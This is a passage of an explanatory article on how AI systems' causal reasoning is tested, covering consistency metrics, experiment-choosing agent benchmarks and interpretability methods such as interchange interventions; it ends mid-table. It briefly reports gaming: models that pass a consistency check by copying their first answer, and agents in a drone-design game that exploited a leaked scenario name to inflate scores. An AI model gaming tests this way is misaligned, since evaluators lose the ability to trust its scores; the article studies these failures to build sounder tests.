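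Suppose 100 patients got a treatment and recovered, and 50 of them would not have recovered without it. A system has to work out from each patient's description whether the patient recovered and whether the patient would have recovered untreated. Three systems each get 160 of the 200 answers right:

| System | Its 40 mistakes | Accuracy | Implied PN | N-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 20 factual and 20 counterfactual, all about different patients | 80% | 50% | 40% |
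| Clustered | 20 factual and 20 counterfactual, about the same 20 patients | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| One-sided | 40 counterfactual, all denying that the treatment was necessary | 80% | 10% | 40% |

(The scattered and clustered systems' mistakes fall equally on patients who needed the treatment and patients who did not.)

The scattered system misjudges twice as many patients as the clustered one, although both have the right PN. The one-sided system has the same N-IR as the scattered one but makes the treatment look almost useless. Testers should therefore report both PN and N-IR.

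Despite their name, inconsistency rates compare a system's answers with the truth, so they require an answer key. They also don't test whether wrong answers are coherent. If the treatment saved a patient and the clustered system gets both answers wrong, it predicts that the patient would recover only without the treatment, which reverses the treatment's effect. Hüyük and colleagues still call systems with this pattern of errors "causally consistent".

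They also tried to train a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to be more consistent. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that kind of question but did not improve S-IR on their test puzzle. Asking both questions together and rewarding answers that got the causal relationship right reduced errors on both kinds of question and improved S-IR.

On three further problems, from medicine, engineering and school mathematics, this training roughly halved the model's errors on causes and effects it had practiced. But when the cause was familiar and the effect was new, the model made about twice as many errors as before training. After practicing how A affects B and how B affects C, however, it made 31% fewer errors about how A affects C.

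### Effects along a chain

A system's answer about a whole chain of causes must agree with its answers about the links. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, call this compositional consistency. They measure each effect by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that Y would occur with X and would not occur without it. If X never prevents Y, the PNS equals the average treatment effect. They prove that when causes never prevent their effects and there are no hidden confounders, the PNS of a whole chain is the product of the PNS of its links. The rule also covers more complicated graphs if every path from cause to effect passes through the same intermediate variables, with each stretch between them counting as one link.

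The test is a puzzle about a party with eight guests, simplified here to four: Xinyu, Celine, Daphne and Yasmin. Celine is happy if she gets at least seven candies or if Xinyu is happy. Daphne's happiness depends on Celine's in the same way, and Yasmin's on Daphne's. Each guest independently gets between one and ten candies, with every number equally likely.

Xinyu's happiness makes a difference to Celine's only if Celine gets fewer than seven candies, so the PNS of that link is 0.6. The other two links work the same way. Xinyu's happiness makes a difference to Yasmin's only if Celine, Daphne and Yasmin all get fewer than seven, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Multiplying the effect of Xinyu on Celine by the effect of Celine on Yasmin (0.6 × 0.36) gives the same number, as does multiplying the effect of Xinyu on Daphne by the effect of Daphne on Yasmin (0.36 × 0.6). If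 these calculations give different results when they use a system's own answers, those answers are inconsistent.

Maasch and colleagues distinguish internal consistency, meaning that a system's answers agree with each other, from external validity, meaning that they agree with the truth. The following systems show how the two can come apart:

| System | Each link | Whole chain, asked directly | Product of links | Consistent | Correct |
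|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.216 | yes | yes |
| Understands only the links | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.216 | no | links only |
| Misreads "seven" as "nine" | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.512 | yes | no |
| Repeats the assumption | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

The system that misreads the number has a coherent causal model, but of a slightly different party. The system that repeats the assumption needs no causal model to give perfectly consistent answers, because it answers yes to any question that begins "suppose Xinyu is happy" and no to any that begins "suppose Xinyu is not happy".

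Maasch and colleagues tested seven language models from 2023 and 2024. They calculated each PNS from many yes-or-no answers instead of asking the models for probabilities. A model passed on a quantity if at least 90% of its 1,000 estimates were within 10% of the true value. Only OpenAI's o1 was both correct and consistent. None of the other six models' estimates for the whole chain were within 10% of the true value.

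After GPT-4o saw two worked examples, multiplying its answers about the parts of the chain gave accurate estimates more than 95% of the time on average. But its direct answers about the whole chain were all wrong by the same standard. Testing only the parts would have made it look much more capable than it was.

For most of the models, average error grew steadily with the length of the path between cause and effect. GPT-4o with worked examples did not follow this pattern exactly, but its error was more than ten times as high with six intermediate guests as with three. Only o1 did not get worse. Maasch and colleagues suggest that small errors build up along the chain and that models lose track of long paths. Some of GPT-4o's written answers stopped partway through the graph. The Llama models sometimes compared numbers incorrectly, which is not a causal mistake.

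These results come from one puzzle that o1 already solved, so testing current models would probably require a harder version. The test also needs a large sample, because in a small one the product rule holds only approximately and a system that answers every question correctly could still look inconsistent. According to the project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, the researchers used 1,000 candy distributions for each quantity and repeated each one five times.

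### Answering, intervening and undoing the intervention

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a cheaper check called double counterfactual consistency (DCC), which needs no answer key and works on ordinary problems. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It changes something in the question and answers the new version.
3. It undoes the change and answers again.
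4. The tester compares the first and third answers, and the model passes if they match.

In one problem, a store sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then calculated that if five more of the 40 were smart TVs, 20 would be OLED. When it reversed that change, it got 25 again.

Phi-4 failed on a problem about a collection of 62 toys, 48 of which were not bouncy balls. It correctly answered that there were 14 balls, then raised the total to 70 and got 22. To undo this change, it restored the total to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, and so got 16. That answer was correct for the question it had just written, which still differed from the original.

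The DCC score is the share of problems on which the first and third answers match. Lin and colleagues measured it for six fairly small open models and compared it with accuracy on three sets of problems:

| Problems | Result | Lin and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Accuracy higher than DCC for most models | Models rely on memorized solutions |
| CruxEval, short Python programs | DCC generally higher than accuracy | Memorization has not inflated accuracy |
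| MATH, competition mathematics | Both low for all models | The problems are hard |

They conclude that DCC captures a dimension of causal reasoning that accuracy misses. The two scores differ, but there are simpler explanations. A model that solves nearly every GSM8K problem but fails to undo its own change one time in five would have a DCC of about 80%, even if it had memorized nothing. On CruxEval, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice gets full credit for consistency and none for accuracy. The comparison on MATH has another problem, because the scoring program can treat two ways of writing the same number as different answers.

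DCC doesn't depend on whether the first answer is right, which Lin and colleagues consider an advantage because it separates causal reasoning from general ability. But it also lets systems pass without any causal reasoning. A system that ignored both changes to the television problem would answer 25 all three times and get a perfect score. A system that copied its first answer into the third step would also get a perfect score. The standard procedure makes this copying possible because it puts all three steps in a single response, where the first answer is still visible. On the toy problem, copying would have turned Phi-4's failure into a pass.

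The DCC paper acknowledges that a model can pass by copying its first answer, mainly as a risk when developers use DCC as a reward in training. One example comes from a small, deliberately overtrained Llama model. The question gives Randolph's age as 55 but tells the model to answer 0 unless he is at least 63 years older than Sydney. He is only five years older, so the correct answer is 0, but the model answered 55. After changing the question, it answered "cannot be determined". In the third step, it concluded in its written reasoning that the new rule required a random number, but it answered 55. The model passed, even though its first answer was wrong and its third did not follow from its own reasoning.

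Their main remedy is to stop training early. They also suggest running the three steps as separate prompts, each with access only to the previous step's answer, though they recommend this only where shortcuts are a serious concern, because it costs more. Separate prompts prevent copying but do nothing about a system that ignores the changes. To catch that, the tester has to score the middle answer as well:

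| System | Answers | Standard DCC | With the middle answer scored | With separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out every answer | 25, 20, 25 | passes | passes | passes |
| Ignores both changes | 25, 25, 25 | passes | fails | passes |
| Works out two answers, then copies the first | 25, 20, 25 | passes | passes | cannot copy |

A sound test therefore needs both. Scoring the middle answer requires an answer key, and the main attraction of DCC is that it doesn't need one. A version that takes less work would use only changes that are sure to affect the answer and check that the middle answer differs from the first. This would catch a system that ignores the changes, but not one that responds to them incorrectly.

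Some evidence suggests that DCC measures more than copying. When Lin and colleagues had models retry until their first and third answers matched (about four attempts on average), most models became more accurate on altered GSM8K problems. If matches came only from copying, selecting for them should not have helped. But the comparison models answered only once, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts and a longer response. The same method had mixed results on altered CruxEval problems and gave little or no improvement over worked examples alone on the original GSM8K.

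Developers can also train directly for other kinds of consistency. *Selective Enforcement of Order-Invariant Causal Reasoning in Language Models* describes training Phi-3 not to let order affect its causal judgments. Phi-3's score on a test of this rose from 59%, slightly better than chance, to 98%. The 98% alone is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because the training targeted exactly what the test measures. The model also improved on CLadder's counterfactual questions, which is more informative because the training did not include them.

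### Coherent answers from a wrong causal model

Consistency is necessary for good causal reasoning. If a system can do the arithmetic but often contradicts itself, its answers don't come from a single causal model. But consistency is not sufficient, because a causal model can be coherent and wrong.

Suppose a system reading the patient records mistakes severity for a complication that the treatment causes. It answers that the treatment makes the complication 60 points more common and that the complication lowers recovery by 40 points, so this path reduces recovery by 24 points. It also answers that the treatment otherwise raises recovery by 10 points, which makes the total effect a loss of 14 points. These answers are consistent with each other and match every number in the records. The hospital would still be wrong to stop treating patients, and no further comparison of the system's answers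 with each other would reveal the mistake.

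## Tests in which the system chooses its own experiments

An experiment would reveal this mistake. If the hospital chose at random which new patients to treat, severe cases would be equally common in the treated and untreated groups, which would show that treatment does not cause them. Question-and-answer tests rarely require a system to think of such an experiment. For example, a question about whether treatment helps patients recover already specifies the variable to change and the outcome to watch.

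A system that has to act must decide what to vary, by how much and in what combination, and when to stop. A tester with a simulation can carry out whatever the system recommends and measure the result. Deb and colleagues also let models run experiments, but they scored the causal graphs the models submitted, not whether a recommendation worked.

### Repairing a hidden production system

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, asked 12 language models to repair a production system whose output had dropped. Each problem, or "world", is a hidden structural causal model presented as a greenhouse, a data center, a hospital ward or one of seven other settings. Each world has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause of the drop. The others relieve its symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

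In each turn, the agent (the language model acting in this world) can do one of four things:

- record the signals and settings of 400 units as they currently run
- set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units and record what happens
- run Python code on the data collected so far
- submit a recommended fix and a causal account

It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It never sees the true output, only a reported output that usually tracks it.

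In one greenhouse world, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because of a hidden confounder, the planting cohort. The program assigns causal roles to names at random, so irrigation might do nothing in another world, and knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much.

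### Scoring the fix and the explanation

The score for a fix is the share of the best possible improvement that it achieves. Let U(a) be the average true output under fix a, U(∅) the average if nobody changes anything, and a* the best fix found by a search that can see the hidden model. The benefit is

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))).

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation rate raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter per week. If we treat these figures as the averages, a fix that raises the yield to 1,010 has a benefit of 320/350, or 0.91, and passes, while one that raises it to 1,000 has a benefit of 0.89 and fails. A harmful fix scores 0, the same as doing nothing.

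The causal account has its own score. The agent must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the "decoys" that correlate with the output only through confounding, and give the direction of each lever's effect. The marker and each direction score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The decoy list's score is the number of correct decoys divided by the number of signals in either the agent's list or the true list. The account passes if these scores average at least 0.8.

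The greenhouse world has one lever and two decoys, so there are three items to average:

| Causal account | Marker | Decoys | Lever | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists only one of the two decoys | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 | passes |
| Lists one true decoy and one false one | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.78 | fails |
| Names the wrong marker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | fails |

A world counts as "accepted" if both the fix and the explanation pass, so an agent that finds the right irrigation rate by luck gets no credit for that world unless it also explains the loss.

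### Results on nine causal structures

GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were accepted in fewer than 4%.

Each world has one of nine causal structures, which are meant to make a fix fail if it was chosen from correlations without testing. The table gives the share of worlds in which the recommended fix passed, whether or not the explanation passed. The figures for Opus come from 60 worlds per structure, and those for the GPT models come from three runs on six worlds.

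| Structure | What misleads | What works | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded variable looks like the cause | Changing the setting further upstream | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | Comparing interventions instead | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving the lever the other way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
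| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | Finding that setting and its dose | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | A control changes the reported output but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | Finding the dose in between | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 2% | 6% | 0% |
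| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | Combining them | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subgroup | A treatment helps some units and harms others | Treating only the right units, and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subgroups. For GPT-6 Astra, 6% was one success in 18 attempts. But the pass mark treats partial success as failure. If two causes do equal damage, fixing one has a benefit of about 0.5, which fails just as doing nothing does. In three of the hidden-subgroup worlds, Opus recommended exactly the right rule for whom to treat but left out the fix for the second cause.

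In a separate part of ACED, the agent can still request data and experiments, but it is told what to find out, such as which action improves one outcome without harming another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 79% and 90% on the harder questions, depending on how the researchers set up the agent, and at least 96% on simple yes-or-no questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% to 77% on the harder ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on causal questions that someone else has framed and still fail to find out what is wrong with a system.

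Gemini's results support that conclusion, but choosing what to investigate may not be the only reason for the gap. The question worlds are built from categories instead of continuous quantities, and the agent has only four turns. Gemini also had a lower limit on reply length than the three leading models. That probably doesn't explain its failure at repairs, since Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same limit and found a working fix in a third of the worlds.

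### Where the investigations stopped

The simulation can grade every intervention an agent tries as if it were the final recommendation. Chen and colleagues used these grades to trace how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of worlds in which an agent reached each milestone on its first run.

| Milestone | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
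|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 54% | 13% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same final score but fail at different points. Llama rarely tested a lever that mattered. Gemini tested one in the helpful direction in more than half of the worlds but almost never found a dose or combination that worked. The GPT models also usually found a lever that mattered, but their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose.

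Opus also often failed to test levers in the helpful direction, which the recorded correlations can hide or reverse. It explained fewer than half of the losses it fixed. Once the agents had run a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time, so they had little trouble recognizing success.

The first milestone counts a test only if the agent changed nothing but the lever. A good statistician might instead vary several controls at once in a planned pattern and work out each one's effect, but this approach would earn no credit in the trace. The researchers also acknowledge that the milestones show where an agent stopped, but not whether it stopped because of poor causal reasoning, statistics or search.

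### A simple script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a short scripted procedure that has the same number of experiments:

1. Record one batch of units as they currently run.
2. Rank the settings by how strongly each correlates with the output.
3. Test the top three in both directions.
4. Search for the best dose of the best one or two.

This script fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, while GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, fixed 53%. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus fixed 36.5%.

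That is awkward for a test designed to defeat correlational thinking, but the traps are aimed at fixes chosen from correlations without testing. The script uses correlation only to make a shortlist, then runs experiments to decide what to recommend. It tries both directions, which corrects the mistake when confounding reverses the sign of a correlation, and its dose search finds the middle when too much is as bad as too little. The script can also avoid some traps by ranking only variables it can set. In the greenhouse, the decoys appear to be readings, such as canopy temperature, so they would never make the shortlist.

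The researchers do not report how often the top-ranked control would work if it were used without testing, so it is unclear how much the experiments add to the ranking. They do report that a procedure that tested random controls and doses fixed 13% of the 54 worlds. Experiments evidently help little here without a good way to choose them, such as the ranking.

The script also has a fix rate of about 50%, and it doesn't represent confounders or hidden causes, so this rate doesn't show that an agent has worked out the causal structure. An agent with this rate can find an intervention that works, which is interventional knowledge, but only about one fix in each world. Richens and Everitt's theorem, by contrast, shows that a causal model can be recovered from good decisions under a wide range of interventions.

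Better evidence of causal understanding would have to come from tasks the script does badly. The script doesn't state the mechanism well, so the 43% acceptance rate is more informative than the 53% fix rate. The script also fixed none of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subgroups, but the agents did hardly any better on those.

### Memory, budget and luck

The standard test partly measures note-taking. The script keeps all its data in memory, while an agent sees only the result of its last action and the notes it wrote for itself, though it can run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full conversation history, its fix rate rose from 50% to 65%, well above the script's, and its acceptance rose from 41% to 56%. Acceptance for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, rose from 4% to 19%. The history raised Opus's fix rate by 13 points but barely changed its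 acceptance, and it made no clear difference for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5.

The number of experiments also seems to matter. With 30 experiments instead of 15, Opus's acceptance rose from 17% to 30%. With only 8, its fix rate fell from 39% to 26%.

These comparisons mostly rest on single runs, and results vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same 54 worlds in three runs with nothing changed. By the researchers' significance test, the difference between the first two runs has a p-value of 0.003. GPT-6 Astra's gain from the full history has a p-value of 0.02, so it is less certain than it looks. The gain is still plausible, because Astra's 56% with the full history is higher than all three of its standard runs (41%, 48% and 39%).

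The results will also go out of date quickly, because developers have released newer models since October 2026. *Unsatz* (2026), a test from November, has agents choose experiments in 80 hidden worlds and includes some models that ACED did not, such as Claude Fable 5.1. It also runs classical methods on data from experiments that GPT-6 Astra chose, which helps separate how well an agent chooses experiments from how well it draws conclusions.

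### Choosing an experiment and interpreting it

An agent can fail because it collected poor evidence or because it misread good evidence. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes of failure with a task from child psychology. Certain objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. One blicket is enough under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine. The agent moves objects on and off, observes whether the machine switches on, and then identifies the blickets.

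With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. A test that reduces the remaining hypotheses from N to n gains log₂(N/n) bits of information. If an agent puts one object on the machine and the light stays off, that rules out eight of the 16 "any" hypotheses but at most two of the "all" hypotheses, because most of those require other objects. An agent that keeps testing single objects will therefore learn little about an "all" machine.

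The models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse with "all" rules, and some at times explored less efficiently than they would have by moving at random. GX-Chen and colleagues then gave them data from a program that chose the most informative move each time. Accuracy on "all" rules rose, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to perfect accuracy, so the others were also misreading the evidence. When the researchers had a model list many hypotheses and choose moves to eliminate them, the gap between the two rules disappeared.

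A newer model did much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a similar four-object task. The table shows how often the adults and models identified both the objects and the rule.

| Who chose the tests | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
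| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues report that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on "all" rules. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult.

Other adults watched a recording of someone else's tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, but under the "all" rule, those who watched identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had chosen the tests. A person's score on supplied data may therefore understate what they can learn by experimenting.

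An agent also needs to know what to hold constant. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents spend a budget on observations and interventions to find the direct causes of an outcome. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects the outcome. Changing X will then change the outcome, and an agent can show that X is not a direct cause only by holding Z constant. The agents never held the other candidates constant while testing one. With a larger budget, they only tested more candidates in the same way. ACED would not expose this flaw, because a fix can succeed there even if it works through an intermediate step.

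### Accurate predictions from a wrong graph

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits both a prediction and a causal graph, and its scores on the two can move in opposite directions. A hidden causal model determines the properties of two crystals. The agent sees some earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of the other. The experiments shift a property's base value while its usual causes continue to act on it, so they are not interventions in the strict sense.

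In problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. The 92% is weak evidence of causal knowledge because nobody intervenes on the second crystal and its other properties are visible. An agent can therefore predict the frequency by fitting a formula to those properties, without knowing which of them affect each other.

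Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The supplied experiments seem to have helped it fit the formula but not find the structure.

Many agents also stopped too early. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the allowed experiments unused, and failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent already had. Having the agent check its hypothesis against those data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. That is six more correct answers on 50 problems, each run once, so some of the gain may be luck.

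### Getting the answer from the software

An agent that can act may also score well in ways unrelated to the experiment. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones using data made misleading by selection, measurement error or hidden confounders. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives the drone away to the enemy. Most surviving drones therefore have damaged antennas, so agents may strengthen the antenna when they should leave it weak.

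The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved an average survival rate of 68%. The best possible design would get about 82%, and submitting the original design unchanged gets 49%. By ACED's benefit formula, 68% would score (68 − 49)/(82 − 49), or about 0.58. High survival also didn't require understanding. In the scenarios with hidden confounders, only two attempts reached the best survival level, and the language models that graded the written reports gave both zero for causal reasoning.

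In early runs, the researchers noticed that agents seemed suspiciously well informed in some of their reports. The game's software was leaking the name of the hidden scenario, and one name included the words "trap" and "shift". Across 13 models, agents repeated the leaked name in 20% to 62% of their reports. Their survival rates in those trials averaged 18.5 points higher than after the researchers removed the name. For the model GLM-5.1, the rate was 94% with the leak and 66% without it. Since 94% is higher than the best possible design should allow, something besides the name may also have differed between the two conditions.

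## Testing for a causal model inside the system

Nobody could have learned from the survival rates alone that the leaked scenario name raised them in the drone game. Asking more questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because different mechanisms can give the same answers to any finite set of questions. Suppose three programs add three single digits, a, b and c. One adds a and b and then c, another adds b and c and then a, and the last looks up the answer in a table with 1,000 entries. They give the same answers to all 1,000 single-digit questions, but the table has no entries for larger numbers. Similarly, the networks of Khanzadeh and colleagues got every held-out image right but not every edited one.

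Researchers can also read or change a neural network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute on the way to an answer.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a network trained on the patient records has a unit that registers only whether a patient got the treatment. A probe on that unit could predict severity correctly for 80% of patients, because doctors treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

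Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one unit that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female. A probe could read the subject's gender from this unit without error, but deleting the unit would not change any output because it has no outgoing connections.

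To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. This suggests testing a state by putting a wrong value into it. If the state represents what researchers think it does, the network should make the corresponding mistake.

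### Interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and his collaborators developed a test of this kind. For the addition problem, it works as follows:

1. Write down a causal model of how the network might do the task. Here, a variable S equals a + b, and the answer is S + c.
2. Align S with some part of the network, such as one unit.
3. Run the network on a "base" question, 1 + 2 + 3, and a "source" question, 4 + 5 + 6.
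4. Run the base question again, but replace the activation of the aligned part with its value from the source question.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model. S becomes 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of questions, in which the network's output matches the causal model's.

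A network that stores a + b in one unit and c in another, then adds them, has an IIA of 100%. Suppose another network computes b + c first and also has a spare unit that holds a + b but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read a + b perfectly from the spare unit, but swapping the unit's value leaves the answer at 6. The IIA is 6.7%, the chance that two random pairs of digits have the same sum.

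That baseline is much higher when few outputs are possible. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer for all four possible inputs of a true-or-false task. Six of its 32 swaps fail, which still leaves an IIA of 81.25%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) counts only pairs in which the swap changes the network's output, to isolate the effect of the swap.

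Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds S + 2c, another holds 2S − c, and the output is three fifths of the first plus one fifth of the second, which equals S + c. The units hold 9 and 3 on the base question, and 21 and 12 on the source question. Replacing only the first unit's base value with its source value gives an output of 13.2, and replacing only the second's gives 7.8. The first unit plus twice the second is always 5S. If we set that combination to its source value and keep c at its base value, both units become 15 and the output is 12, as the causal model predicts.

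Finding the right combination means rotating the axes along which we measure the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA for such rotations. In distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the rotation until swaps give the results the causal model predicts, and researchers then measure IIA on held-out pairs. Geiger and colleagues describe using this search on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". The causal model compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. It matched the network after a rotation, although it had not matched any sets of individual units.

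### Flexible alignments can match almost anything

The search picks whichever alignment makes the swaps succeed, so a more flexible alignment can get a higher score from the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that IIA becomes uninformative without limits on the alignment. If the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any network perfectly matches any causal model of its task, under five assumptions:

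- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer can lead to every output, given the right activations.
- The network has room for the causal model's variables in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Because each input produces its own pattern of activations, an unrestricted alignment can treat every pattern separately, like the table with 1,000 entries. It can then map each swap to activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

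Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters were given sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The causal model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear alignment, IIA was essentially perfect even for untrained models with random weights. In one way this is more worrying than the proof, because the theorem assumes that the network does the task correctly and so does not cover those models.

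Flexible alignments did not match every causal model, however. In the task with pairs of objects, the IIA of another causal model, which copies the first object, stayed around 50% with every alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear alignment was too small to find the match, so a low IIA may mean only that the search failed.

### Limits on the alignment and tests on new inputs

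One obvious response is to allow only simple alignments, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, the match using rotations was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task. But this restriction works only if networks store variables in a form that rotations can find, and some small networks don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible an alignment should be. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which can memorize the answers they are supposed to read if they are too complex.

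Another reply is to test the alignment on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible alignment failed. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child who compares shapes and faces uses a general notion of "same", the child should also be able to compare arrows. An alignment that works only for the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Testing on new inputs is a better reply than limiting the alignment's flexibility, because how a system handles new cases matters to anyone relying on it, while a limit on flexibility is partly a guess about how networks store information.

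Neither precaution is enough on its own. *Parasite Features* shows that even linear alignments can create a connection that the network doesn't use. One experiment looks at the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a task Llama 3.1 8B gets right more than 99% of the time. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping "no carry" from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations alone could not produce such results reliably, but rotations followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions could.

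Within those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Another direction, at right angles to the first, moved the answer up or down by 10. The alignment had linked these two directions. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Stronger evidence is that the researchers could also make the carry direction change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. In another model, they found an alignment under which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

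Such absurd causal models make good controls. If an alignment method can match one of them to the network, or can match a causal model to a network with random weights, a high IIA for a plausible causal model is weak evidence that the network implements it.

### A good route planner with an impossible map

A network's outputs can also show that its model of the world is incoherent, if the test looks far enough ahead. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why checking one step at a time is not enough. In a simplified version of Connect 4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

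Researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted next turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations.

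The researchers then introduced two metrics. Both treat a continuation as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

- **Compression** uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both. Compression precision is the share of such pairs for which it does.
- **Distinction** uses two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are then legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only that route. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the model that are real.

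| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
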